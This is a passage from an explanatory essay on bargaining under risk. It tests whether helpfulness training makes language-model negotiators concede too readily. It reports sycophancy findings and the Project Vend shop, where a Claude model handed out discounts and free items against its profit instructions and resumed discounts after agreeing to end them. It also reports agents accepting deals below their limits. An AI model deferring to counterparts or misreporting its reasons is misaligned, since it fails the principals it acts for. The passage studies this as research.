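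Supply contracts often have this form. Liang and Xu's buyers could not be sure how many units they would sell, so a risk-averse buyer should have wanted a discount. Yet the buyer overpaid in most of the loss-making contracts, whereas fear of a bad outcome would have led those buyers to seek a lower price.

Exposure to risk can also help a bargainer when every possible deal is at least as good as disagreement. In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) had 48 students at Maastricht University bargain in pairs for ten rounds. Each pair had four minutes to agree on a fixed payment to one of them. The other, the residual claimant, got the rest of a sum whose size they learned only afterwards. The sum was €20 on average in every round, but the risk varied from none to an even chance of €12 or €28. If they didn't agree, both got nothing.

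The claimants got better terms when the sum was riskier. With a certain €20, the average agreed payment was €10.16, which left the claimant €9.84. With €12 or €28, the payment fell to €8.80, which left €11.20 on average. But bargaining also broke down more often, in 19% of cases instead of 4%. Counting those cases as zero, the claimants' average goes from about €9.43 to €9.09, so the better terms did not make up for the lost deals at the highest level of risk. (With an equal chance of €12, €20 or €28, they did.)

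Embrey and colleagues were testing a theory by the economist Lucy White, which predicts that the claimant gets better terms because a cautious person with an uncertain income values extra money more and holds out for it. The theory also predicts that the more risk-averse claimants benefit most, but this was wrong. After allowing for each claimant's risk aversion, agreements over a risky sum were worth about €0.63 more to the less risk-averse claimants than agreements over a certain sum, while the more risk-averse claimants had no significant gain. Part of the reason seems to be that the players with the fixed payment, especially the cautious ones, demanded less and conceded more when the sum was risky, even though they didn't bear the risk.

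In this game, more risk-averse players agreed to worse terms for any given sum, whichever role they played, as Nash's model predicts.

### How large the effect is in people

From the same experiment, Embrey and colleagues estimate that a fixed-payment player with square-root utility would agree to about €1 less than a risk-neutral one, out of €20. Nash's formula gives a difference of €3.33 when the counterpart is risk-neutral. Some of the gap may come from error in measuring the students' attitudes to risk. But when the sum was certain, nearly all the agreements were equal splits, which left little variation for attitudes to risk to explain.

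Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, ran three experiments with people to test what the main bargaining models predict about risk aversion. The results supported the predictions only modestly. With the sums of money used, risk aversion seemed to have a smaller effect than focal points. A focal point is an outcome that stands out to both parties, such as an equal split, so that each expects the other to settle on it.

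Focal points can strongly influence bargaining. Roth and Malouf describe an earlier experiment in which they had players divide 100 lottery tickets instead of money. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. Because a player could only win or not win, more tickets were always better, and in theory a player's attitude to risk should not affect the bargaining. One player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. Nash's model predicts 50 tickets each, whatever the prizes.

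When the players knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally. When they knew both prizes, the player with the small prize got an average of 34.6 more tickets than the other player, a division of about 67 to 33. That is most of the way from an equal division to 75 to 25, which would have made their expected winnings equal. Only 19 pairs took part, but the shift is about as large as the one Nash's formula gives for a bargainer with square-root utility, even though risk aversion should not have affected the division.

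If language models bargain as people do, the effect of an obvious fair division can hide the effect of a bargainer's attitude to risk or be mistaken for it. Lottery choices can help to answer the separate question of how risk averse the models are.

### Pessimism looks like risk aversion

A bargainer can act only on the breakdown risk it believes in. In the example with a later offer of $60, the true risk was 20% and the cautious party's threshold was $38.40. A risk-neutral party that wrongly believed the risk was 36% would have the same threshold (0.64 × $60 = $38.40), so it would accept and refuse the same offers as the cautious party.

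Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, shows that this problem affects studies of human bargaining too. In his example, a bargainer who fails to reach a deal receives 100 or 200 with equal probability. A risk-neutral bargainer would settle for 150, and one with square-root utility for about 146. But if the second bargainer is slightly optimistic and puts the chance of getting 200 at 54%, it will also hold out for 150. By the same arithmetic, a risk-neutral bargainer who puts that chance at 46% would settle for 146. Someone who sees only the offers and acceptances therefore cannot tell which bargainer is risk-averse.

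Dickinson therefore measured both risk aversion and optimism in 63 pairs of bargainers. To measure risk aversion, the experiment first had them choose between safer and riskier lotteries. They then bargained for 15 rounds. In ten of these, a random draw divided the money if they failed to agree. Before each of those ten rounds, they said what they expected the draw to give them, with a small reward for accuracy. On average, they were slightly risk averse and too optimistic. Optimistic pairs were significantly more likely to end in dispute, while risk aversion had no significant effect on the number of disputes. There was some evidence that risk aversion led sellers to accept worse settlements. In this experiment, beliefs mattered more than attitudes to risk, so a study that measured only attitudes to risk would have missed the larger effect.

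An experimenter can state the odds in a language model's prompt, but a bargainer who knows the odds may still give the bad outcome too much weight. Volij and Winter analyse a bargainer who values money in proportion to the amount but treats the chance of the talks continuing as lower than it is, for instance by squaring it, so that 80% counts as 64%. They show that in the game with a fixed breakdown risk, where a breakdown leaves both sides with nothing, this bargainer behaves exactly like one with square-root utility. An experimenter could not tell the two apart by varying the odds, because their thresholds match at every level of risk.

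Raising the disagreement payoff can do this. The table uses the acceptance rule again, with a later offer of $60 and a true breakdown risk of 20%.

| Bargainer | Threshold if no deal pays $0 | Threshold if no deal pays $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, believes the risk is 20% | $48.00 | $52.00 |
| Square-root utility, believes the risk is 20% | $38.40 | $50.29 |
| Risk neutral, believes the risk is 36% | $38.40 | $45.60 |

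The square-root curve is steepest near zero, so most of this bargainer's caution comes from the prospect of getting nothing, and a fallback of $20 removes most of it. The pessimist still overestimates the risk that the talks will collapse and still accepts too little. The contrast would be smaller with a curve that is less steep near zero. An experimenter can also ask the bargainer for its estimate of that risk, as Dickinson did, though a language model's stated estimate may not match the one its choices reflect.

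## How training for helpfulness and politeness could favour settlement

A bargainer that is neither cautious nor pessimistic might still accept $38.40 when $60 could follow, simply because it is averse to saying no. The training hypothesis is that chat models acquire this aversion because developers train them to be helpful and polite to whoever is writing to them, which in a negotiation is the counterpart.

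### The cost of refusing

This dislike adds one term to the acceptance rule. A risk-neutral party with a refusal cost accepts an offer of x if

x ≥ (1 − p) · y + p · d − k

where y is the later offer, p the breakdown risk, d the disagreement payoff and k the refusal cost. In the earlier example the risk-neutral threshold was $48, and a refusal cost of $9.60 brings it down to $38.40, as square-root utility or an exaggerated breakdown risk did.

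A refusal cost lowers the threshold by the same amount whatever the breakdown risk. If the $60 is certain to come, a risk-averse party holds out for all of it, while a party with a refusal cost accepts $50.40. On a final offer, the threshold for the party with a refusal cost is d − k, so it will accept a small loss.

The formula counts only one refusal. A long negotiation may need many, and then even a tiny refusal cost can cause a large loss. Suppose that two risk-neutral parties take turns proposing how to divide $100, and that one of them has a refusal cost of $1 each time it says no. The other party knows this and makes the first offer. The table shows what the party with the refusal cost gets.

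| Breakdown risk per refusal | No refusal cost | Refusal cost of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $44.44 | $41.67 |
| 5% | $48.72 | $38.46 |
| 1% | $49.75 | $0 |

When breakdown is unlikely, the counterpart can insist on a lopsided division at almost no risk, while each refusal costs the other party another dollar. The square-root bargainer still kept about a third of the money in these conditions. The result is so extreme because the cost of refusing never shrinks and the counterpart knows this, but it still gives a reason to worry about counterparts who keep asking.

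### Four forms of accommodation

The refusal cost describes reluctance to refuse, but a model could be accommodating in other ways. It may defer to what the other party says. If a seller falsely writes that nobody will find such a bike for under $65, a deferential buyer believes it and bargains sensibly on that basis. A model may also care about the seller's gain and count part of it as its own. Or it may treat any deal as completing its task and no deal as a failure.

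The next table shows the smallest share of $100 that each kind of bargainer would accept if the later offer is $60 and a bargainer who makes no deal gets nothing. All the bargainers are risk neutral, and a negative figure is a loss.

| Bargainer | Later offer certain | 20% breakdown risk | Final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about its own payoff | $60 | $48 | $0 |
| Reluctant to refuse (refusal cost of $10) | $50 | $38 | −$10 |
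| Believes the counterpart's claim that it will never offer more than $40 | $40 | $32 | $0 |
| Values each dollar the counterpart gets at 25 cents | $60 | $41.33 | −$33.33 |
| Values closing a deal at $10 | $60 | $46 | −$10 |

An agent that stops conceding when breakdown becomes impossible is not necessarily risk averse. As the table shows, a bargainer that cares about the counterpart, or about closing a deal, also holds out for the full $60 once a deal is certain to follow. A loss-making final offer is a better test for risk aversion than removing the risk of breakdown.

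An experimenter can test for deference by limiting both sides to exchanging numbers, so that the counterpart can make no claims for the model to believe. To test for a drive to close a deal, the experimenter can tell the model that walking away from a poor offer counts as success.

Most existing evidence does not distinguish between these forms. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that schedule meetings and negotiate purchases for a user. Leading models usually completed the task but often accepted poor meeting times or deals, and telling them to act in the user's best interest helped only partly. A drive to close would produce this pattern, but so would reluctance to refuse or bad planning. In negotiations run by Albayaydh and Zhao, one agent made a counter-proposal and wrote "ACCEPT" after it, agreeing to its own offer. That looks like eagerness to finish, though the agent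 may have been confused about the format.

A tendency to avoid refusing does not easily explain some early concessions. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a small model playing the buyer opened below its target price only 3% of the time before any negotiation training. An opening offer rejects nothing, although a low bid is close to a refusal if the seller has already named a price.

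The informed sellers in the car negotiations run by Cosentino and colleagues conceded without reliably getting anything back, and concern for the buyer may be one reason.

### From raters' preferences to the model's habits

The proposed causal chain begins with the people who compare a model's answers during post-training. A 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, cited in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

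Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. Agreeing may seem kinder to the user, or the rater may share the mistake and think the answer is right. A model that learns to be kind to the person it is talking to might well concede on price, but rewarding it for repeating a common misconception would teach it nothing about prices.

The second link is the reward model, which learns to predict the raters' judgements. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. For about 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

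Training then strengthens whatever the reward favours. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the probability of a reply after training is proportional to

(its probability before training) × e^(βr)

where r is the reward for the reply and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its replies, and that agreeing replies always score one point more than correcting ones. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.72, and the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2 it agrees 65% of the time. If the correcting replies score one point more instead, β = 1 lowers agreement from 20% to 8%.

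The effect of training also depends on how likely the model was to agree beforehand. A model that agreed only once in a thousand replies would still agree fewer than three times in a thousand after training with β = 1. The same training has a much larger effect when the model was almost equally likely to agree or refuse. Whether to take $65 for a bike or try once more is a close call, so a small learned preference for agreement could affect it considerably.

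Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect by having a model draft several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more drafts made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. After reinforcement learning, the model was also more sycophantic overall than before.

There is thus direct evidence for each link up to this point, at least for questions of fact. None of it comes from negotiations.

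### The counterpart in the user's place

Much of a chat model's training consists of conversations with a fixed layout. A system prompt gives general instructions, the user writes a message, and the assistant replies. When a model negotiates, the system prompt often contains the principal's wishes. In the sample code that Albayaydh and Zhao published with their experiments, each agent receives the other agent's messages in the user's slot.

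Training rewards the model for satisfying whoever writes in the user's slot. In such a negotiation the counterpart writes there, which could explain why a model trained to please its principal would also try to please the counterpart. This is an inference, because Albayaydh and Zhao did not vary the layout. They also acknowledge that distinguishing sycophantic concession from bad reasoning would require a separate study.

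There is some evidence that where a message appears affects how a model responds to it. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models financial questions along with invented information about the user's preferences, which pointed to a wrong answer. On one set of questions, GPT-5.2 was right 49% of the time when this information was in the prompt and 79% when it came from a memory tool. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 55% and 73%. Some of the other models showed little difference, and on a second set of tasks the effect was reversed for Opus. The information was about the user in both cases, so the experiment did not directly test what happens when a counterpart's messages appear in the user's slot.

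The role that the prompt assigns to the model can matter even more. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* describes a test in which a model told to act as a casual friend agreed with the user on 93% of sycophancy-prone topics. With no role it agreed on 5%, and as an expert on 2%, according to *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026). A purchasing agent with a formal brief might therefore show little of the sycophancy that the same model shows in casual chat. (The cowboy who bought the bike was presumably closer to the friend than to the expert.)

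Deference to other agents may also be a separate habit from deference to users. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had six models discuss a user's false claim. They distinguish agreement with the user from conformity, meaning agreement with the other models, and their sycophancy scores measure only agreement with the user. When a counterpart's agent occupies the user's slot, it partly resembles both a user and another model, so it is unclear which habit would apply.

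### What sycophancy looks like inside a model

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that produce sycophancy. They gave three small models multiple-choice science questions that the models could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong option, with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", the models often switched to it.

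A language model processes text in layers, each containing attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another. The researchers ran each question with and without the user's opinion. They then copied the activity of individual heads from the run without the opinion into the run with it, to see which heads restored the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model did not start retrieving its answer until layer 17. Replacing the activity of four early heads cut the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%, on questions chosen because the model had adopted the user's opinion on all of them.

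To find out whether post-training creates this mechanism, the researchers repeated the test on the base version of the same Llama model, which had only been pretrained. Seven of the ten most influential opinion heads were the same in both versions. But the post-trained version's ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base version (0.116 against 0.051, where 1 means that a head fully accounts for the switch). The heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed.

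This fits the hypothesis that post-training amplifies a tendency already present in the text a model learns from. It is only one pair of models, however, and the comparison has a flaw for the present purpose. The base model has no chat layout, so it read the question as plain text, while the post-trained model read it as a user's message. Some of the difference may come from the layout and not from the training. (Post-training may also change a model's attitude to risk, so a similar comparison of bargaining behaviour would need to measure both.)

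Chen and colleagues also tried a vaguer kind of pressure, in which the user said the answer did not seem right and asked "Are you sure?" without proposing a different one. Only four of the ten most influential heads were the same as before, and some of the new ones worked by suppressing the correct answer. Llama gave in on 38.6% of the questions it could answer correctly, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%.

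In a negotiation, "I can't accept that" is closer to vague pressure, while "how about $65?" is closer to a stated opinion. If these two kinds of pressure act through largely different components of a model even on science questions, the model's resistance to one may not reliably predict its resistance to the other.

### Agreeable characters and financial questions

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether a model becomes more sycophantic when it plays a more agreeable character. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small models play them. Each model first rated the personas on a standard questionnaire about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then responded in character to 4,950 opinions from users who asked whether it agreed.

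In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the more agreeable personas agreed less often, with a correlation of about −0.48.

These models evidently associate an agreeable character with agreeing, but the experiment changed the prompt, not the training. It may be more relevant that in all nine models where agreeableness mattered, the average persona agreed less often than the model did as a plain assistant. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time as an assistant and 5% on average with a persona. The default assistant may itself be an unusually agreeable character, as the training hypothesis would suggest. Alternatively, any detailed character may make a model agree less by giving it something to be consistent with, which is closer to the paper's explanation.

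The financial tests by Zhao and colleagues are a better guide to how current models behave at work. After a model answered, the user told it that it was wrong and, in some tests, also proposed a different, incorrect answer. Zhao and colleagues describe the resulting drops in accuracy as low to modest, which differs from earlier findings on sycophancy.

That description fits some models better than others. When the user proposed a wrong answer, average accuracy fell from 84% to 71% on one set of questions and from 52% to 37% on a set of tasks that required tools. GPT-5.2 showed no deference on either set, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 87% to 45% on the first. Post-training therefore doesn't seem to produce deference inevitably, and the details of each developer's training probably matter a great deal.

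The invented user preferences lowered accuracy more than open contradiction did. They reduced the average on the first set of questions to about 40%, while neutral text of the same kind had almost no effect. Bargaining messages mostly state what someone wants, so the invented preferences may be the closer comparison. But an assistant is supposed to take its user's preferences into account and has no such duty to a counterpart. On the first set, the models acknowledged the influence in only 23% to 49% of their answers when the preferences were in the prompt, so asking an agent why it conceded may not reveal much.

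### Does giving way on facts predict giving way on price?

No published study appears to have measured both sycophancy and concession in bargaining in the same models. Most tests of sycophancy could not show whether the two are linked because, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, the early studies mainly checked whether a model's answer or opinion changed and did not score its actions separately. Earlier work cited by Kasprova and colleagues found that even within conversation, the different forms of sycophancy are only weakly correlated.

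A model that gives way to users on factual questions might give way even more easily on price, because a factual question has a right answer the model can hold on to and a price does not. But this tendency may not carry over to bargaining, because a negotiating agent usually has explicit instructions to get a good price. Conceding goes against those instructions, while agreeing with a user's mistake often doesn't conflict with anything in the prompt.

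The few comparisons that can be made across studies do not favour a simple link between eagerness to please and early concession. Gemini 3 Pro was among the models most affected by the user's stated preferences in the financial tests, where its accuracy on the first set fell from 83% to 24%. Yet it bargained hard in Liang and Xu's negotiations. One model in two very different tests is weak evidence, but a general tendency to please should have made it a softer bargainer.

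Changing a model's character strongly affected how much it agreed with opinions, but aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices in the office marketplace run by Anthropic. The two results came from different models, and telling a model to haggle hard is not quite the same as giving it a disagreeable personality.

A proper test would measure, in many models, how often each gives way to a false claim and how low its acceptance threshold is when given the odds. It would have to control for general ability, because a weak model may do badly on both measures for reasons unrelated to agreeableness. A researcher could also steer a single model against agreement and see whether it bargained harder.

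### Discounts at the office shop

The best-known case for the training hypothesis is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop from a self-service fridge in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with instructions to make a profit. Employees messaged it to request products and haggle. They persuaded it to issue many discount codes, and it let other customers use these codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube.

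Fear of losing a sale might explain a discount, but not a free cube. The shop would have been better off with no deal, because it would still have had the cube to sell.

The model also seemed reluctant to refuse even after accepting a good argument for doing so. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost all the customers were Anthropic staff. The model agreed and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It could have been deferring to whoever had written last, though Anthropic also reports that the model had serious trouble with memory.

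Other mistakes do not look like accommodation. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind, whereas an agent that was merely eager to please would have said yes. The model also sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking the cost.

In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. The second phase used newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive, meant to impose discipline. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model, approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

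Pricing errors alone would not obviously explain why the model's generosity returned as refunds, although the shop's expansion could have increased refunds by itself. Miscalculation had clearly played a part too, since requiring the model to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price was among the most effective changes. Unwise discounts also fell because the prompts improved and customers had begun to tire of asking for them.

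Anthropic still suspected the training, and wrote that the models had acted like "a friend who just wants to be nice". It did not run the shop with a differently trained model.

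## Changing the no-deal payoff, the chance of breakdown and the stakes

An experimenter who cannot retrain a model can still easily use the prompt to vary the no-deal payoff, the risk of breakdown and the stakes, meaning the scale of all the payoffs. Risk aversion and a refusal cost may produce the same acceptance threshold in one negotiation, but changing these terms shifts the threshold by a different amount under each explanation.

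### One threshold, two explanations

In the example used so far, refusing an offer gives an 80% chance of $60 later and a 20% chance of nothing. A bargainer with square-root utility and a risk-neutral one with a refusal cost of $9.60 then have the same threshold, $38.40, so repeating this negotiation would not distinguish them. The table shows how their thresholds move when one feature of the example changes at a time.

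| Bargainer | As before | No deal pays $30 | No breakdown risk | All sums ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral, no refusal cost | $48.00 | $54.00 | $60.00 | $480.00 |
| Risk averse (square root) | $38.40 | $53.18 | $60.00 | $384.00 |
| Refusal cost fixed at $9.60 | $38.40 | $44.40 | $50.40 | $470.40 |
| Refusal cost of 16% of the later offer | $38.40 | $44.40 | $50.40 | $384.00 |

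With $30 to fall back on, the risk-averse bargainer's threshold rises by almost $15, while the accommodating bargainer's rises by only $6, which is 20% of $30. The accommodating bargainer would now accept an offer of $47, and the risk-averse bargainer would reject it. The same offer would also distinguish accommodation from pessimism, since a risk-neutral bargainer who wrongly put the breakdown risk at 36% would now want at least $49.20.

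If there is no breakdown risk, an offer of $55 distinguishes between the two explanations. The model has to believe that it will receive the $60, so the experiment's software, not the counterpart, should guarantee it. Accepting $55 would then be evidence against risk aversion, but refusing it would not be evidence for risk aversion, because some accommodating models would also wait for the $60.

A real model may be both cautious and accommodating, and two conditions can measure how much each trait lowers its threshold. Suppose the model accepts $56 or more when the later $60 is certain. Caution cannot explain the $4 gap because there is no risk, so the refusal cost is $4. Suppose also that its threshold is $38.40 when the breakdown risk is 20%, which is $9.60 below the risk-neutral figure. The refusal cost accounts for $4 of this difference and caution for the other $5.60. The $30 fallback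 can serve as a check. If the model's utility is a power of the amount, like the square root but less curved, its threshold with that fallback should be about $49.40.

Changing the stakes separates the two explanations less well. With square-root utility, a threshold of $38.40 becomes $384 when every sum is ten times larger, so the bargainer still settles for 64% of the later offer. With a fixed refusal cost of $9.60, the threshold rises to 78% of the later offer because the cost is small relative to the larger sums. But the training hypothesis doesn't require a fixed dollar cost. A model might be more reluctant to turn down a large offer than a small one, and if its refusal cost grows in proportion to the sums, its threshold is also $384. Risk aversion doesn't have to follow a square root either, and with other utility functions a bargainer can become more or less cautious as the sums grow.

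### Taking less than a sure alternative

A sharper test removes all uncertainty. The counterpart makes a final offer of $10, and the model gets $40 for certain if it refuses. Neither risk aversion nor pessimism could justify accepting the offer.

Some of the loss-making acceptances described earlier had this form, with a disagreement payoff of zero. With a positive disagreement payoff, every outcome is a gain, so the model does not have to handle negative numbers. Testing a range of offers can then measure the refusal cost directly. If refusing pays a sure $40 and the model accepts $31 but not $30, its refusal cost is between $9 and $10.

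Accepting the $10 would rule out risk aversion, but it would not show that the model was accommodating its counterpart. The model may have misread the payoffs, or it may answer "accept" to almost anything. The test therefore needs a comprehension check, in which the experimenter asks the model in a separate conversation what it would receive from each answer. The experimenter can also offer a plain choice between the same $10 and $40, with no counterpart, and list the options in both orders. If the model picks $40 from the list and then accepts $10 from a counterpart, it has understood the sums, and something about the counterpart changed its choice.

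Bergemann and colleagues point out that a model that trades beyond its limit has also failed to follow its prompt, so the mistake could reflect poor economic reasoning or disobedience. An experimenter could state only the payoffs, with no rule about what to accept, but then the prompt might not make clear that the model's goal is money.

A model may also accept a low offer because it values the counterpart's gain. If the two sides are dividing $100, a model that accepts $10 gives up $30, and the counterpart gets $90 instead of nothing. A model that values each of the counterpart's dollars at more than about 33 cents would therefore accept. The experimenter can rule out this motive by paying the counterpart $90 whatever the model answers. A model that still accepts must dislike refusing or value the deal itself.

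Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the basic version of this test on twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The models played the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 points. A responder that refused the offer got nothing in one version and a guaranteed 40 points in the other.

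Bin Tareaf first had each model respond to offers from its own copies, but seven of the nine models never received an offer between 30 and 40 points. Only offers in that range can show whether a model is following human custom or the payoffs. People often refuse less than about a third of the total, so custom and the payoffs both favour refusal below 30 points and acceptance above 40. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each.

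Only R1-Distill, the one model trained specifically for reasoning, put its threshold in the right place. When refusing paid 40, it refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two other models moved their thresholds in the right direction but not to the right place. One of them, Qwen3-32B, began refusing offers of up to 30 but still accepted 33 and 37, as if it had learned the human custom without comparing the offer with the payoff for refusing. Two more moved their thresholds the wrong way, including Qwen2.5-14B, which accepted much lower offers once refusing paid more.

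Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Risk aversion cannot explain that choice. A habit of answering "accept" explains the acceptances at least as well as extreme accommodation, which would mean the model was willing to give up at least 30 points to avoid refusing. Accommodation is doubtful because the model offered only 22 points on average when proposing, well below the human average of 40. Bin Tareaf had also turned off the Qwen3 models' option to reason before answering, and did not ask whether they understood the payoffs.

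Two of the other models, Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5, refused nearly every offer even when refusing earned them nothing, so chat training evidently does not make every model reluctant to refuse.

The same work shows why the order of the options needs checking. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Reversing the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In a bargaining test, researchers could easily mistake an effect of this size for accommodation.

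These models are small, and Bin Tareaf notes that the results do not establish how frontier models behave. The one success came from the only reasoning model, and a single case is weak evidence that reasoning training was the cause.

### How people react to a better fallback

In *How Sensitive Are Bargaining Outcomes to Changes in Disagreement Payoffs?* (2013), Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich had people bargain over a fixed sum of money with changing opponents. The two sides had unequal disagreement payoffs, which varied from one negotiation to the next, and both sides knew both payoffs before they started. In one version, the two sides named their demands at the same time and got them only if the total did not exceed the fixed sum. In another, they bargained freely.

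If both parties are risk neutral, Nash's rule predicts that an extra dollar on a party's own disagreement payoff raises its share by 50 cents, and that an extra dollar on the other party's lowers it by 50 cents. People's agreements moved in these directions, but changes in either party's disagreement payoff had much less effect than predicted. This held in both versions of the game and when the sum was four times as large.

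Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard expected-utility models cannot account for this, even when they allow for risk aversion. The reason is easiest to see under Nash's rule. Suppose two parties have reached an agreement, and an experimenter then moves a dollar from B's disagreement payoff to A's. If A also gets one more dollar from the deal and B one less, each party's gain over having no deal is unchanged. If their caution does not depend on how much they have, their bargaining positions are also unchanged, so this must be the new agreement. The two changes have together moved the deal by a full dollar, so if one moved it by less than 50 cents, the other must have moved it by more.

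Economists usually assume that people become less cautious as they have more, and square-root utility has this property. The two effects then add up to more than a dollar, so risk aversion makes the underreaction harder to explain. This argument depends on each party caring only about its own money, weighing outcomes by their probabilities and not becoming more cautious as it gets richer, and on the agreement following Nash's rule.

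Preferences about the other side's payoff can explain the result. In the table, two parties divide $100. Each party in the last row loses 50 cents' worth of satisfaction for every dollar it is behind, and 25 cents' worth for every dollar it is ahead. These weights are invented for the example.

| Both parties are | A's share if neither has a fallback | A's share if A has $60 | A's share if B has $60 |
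|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | $50.00 | $80.00 | $20.00 |
| Risk averse (square root) | $50.00 | $85.89 | $14.11 |
| Averse to inequality | $50.00 | $65.00 | $35.00 |

Compared with risk-neutral parties, inequality-averse parties react half as much and risk-averse parties react more. Inequality aversion therefore works as Anbarci and Feltovich's explanation, although a strong pull towards equal splits as a convention might work as well.

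A similar underreaction by a language model would count against risk aversion as the whole explanation for its concessions. But it would not point to a reluctance to refuse, because Nash's rule still predicts a shift of 50 cents for each dollar if refusing lowers each side's payoff by a fixed amount. Underreaction is better evidence of a fairness norm or some other concern with how the two shares compare.

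Even with real money and a controlled no-deal payoff, it can be hard to tell caution from generosity. Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, had 107 students at Rutgers University play a bargaining game. In some sessions both players began with five units, and in others one had seven and the other three. Each player divided their units between a joint pot and private "defence", and the experimenters added one unit to the pot. Both players then said how much of the pot they wanted. If their claims added up to more than the pot, either could concede and take what the other's claim left. If neither conceded, a lottery gave one of them the entire pot, and spending more on defence improved a player's chances of winning it.

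In the simplest version, two risk-neutral players would each put three units into defence, leaving a pot of five, and each would demand three. Conceding would give a player two units for certain, while the draw would be worth 2.5 on average, so neither would concede and every round would end in the draw. But across all the versions, 40% of rounds ended peacefully.

A player who settled for two units may have feared getting nothing, or may have wanted to make sure their opponent got something too. Clarke and Sopher tried two ways of finding out which.

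The first test used a separate task in which the players chose between safer and riskier lotteries. If fear of the draw had led people to compromise, those who chose the safer lotteries should have compromised more often, but there was no correlation. This is evidence against risk aversion, but the lottery task always came last, so the bargaining may have affected the players' choices in it, and about one player in six answered inconsistently.

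Clarke and Sopher then looked at how much the compromisers had put into defence earlier in the same round. A cautious player would presumably put in more than the risk-neutral amount and a generous player less, since spending less left more to share. About 34% of the compromisers had put in more and about 34% less. In their introduction, Clarke and Sopher describe this as evidence for both motives, but in their discussion they conclude more cautiously that the cause is unclear. The cautious conclusion seems right, because a player might also spend heavily on defence to win the whole pot. Having the students play against a computer would have been more informative, because they would have had nobody to be generous to.

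Clarke and Sopher paid the students between nothing and $16 for the bargaining, and had expected them to be almost risk neutral about such small sums. They cite the economist Matthew Rabin's argument that if people's caution came from how they value their total wealth, anyone noticeably cautious about a few dollars would have to be absurdly cautious about large sums. This argument gives no reason to expect a language model to be risk neutral, because a model has no wealth outside the prompt that would make the sums in it small by comparison.

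### The cost of delay and the risk of breakdown

Language-model experiments have varied the disagreement payoff less often than the loss from delay. In Liang and Xu's negotiations over supply contracts, each agent had a patience level between 0 and 1, and both agents knew both levels. Each further round multiplied the value of an agent's profit by its patience level, so at a patience of 0.9, a profit of 100 agreed in the third round was worth only 81.

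The less patient side got less, as the theory predicts, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. When the buyer had a patience of 0.4 and the seller 0.9, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted 13% or so. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, the buyer got 71%, compared with a predicted 91% or so. In the extreme cases, all nine models reached splits closer to even than the theory predicts. The strongest models did the same when they bargained against other developers' models.

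This resembles how people underreact to their fallbacks, and the cause is equally uncertain. The models may have preferred even splits or given the patience numbers too little weight. Accommodation is a less natural explanation, because the weaker side ran on the same model in the main experiment and should have been just as willing to give way.

Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that Liang and Xu's analysis could explain. That figure sounds larger than it is, since the four factors in the analysis explained only about 15% of the total variation. (The developer was not one of the four.)

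Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations with no mention of patience and no penalty for delay. The average length rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, so early settlement depended at least partly on the payoffs. But this result does not distinguish caution from accommodation. Suppose a later offer of $60 is certain and waiting for it costs 10%. A risk-averse bargainer accepts as little as $54 now, and a bargainer with a refusal cost of $9.60 accepts as little as $44.40. If waiting becomes free, both thresholds rise by $6. Fear of no deal could also have persisted, because the ten-round limit remained.

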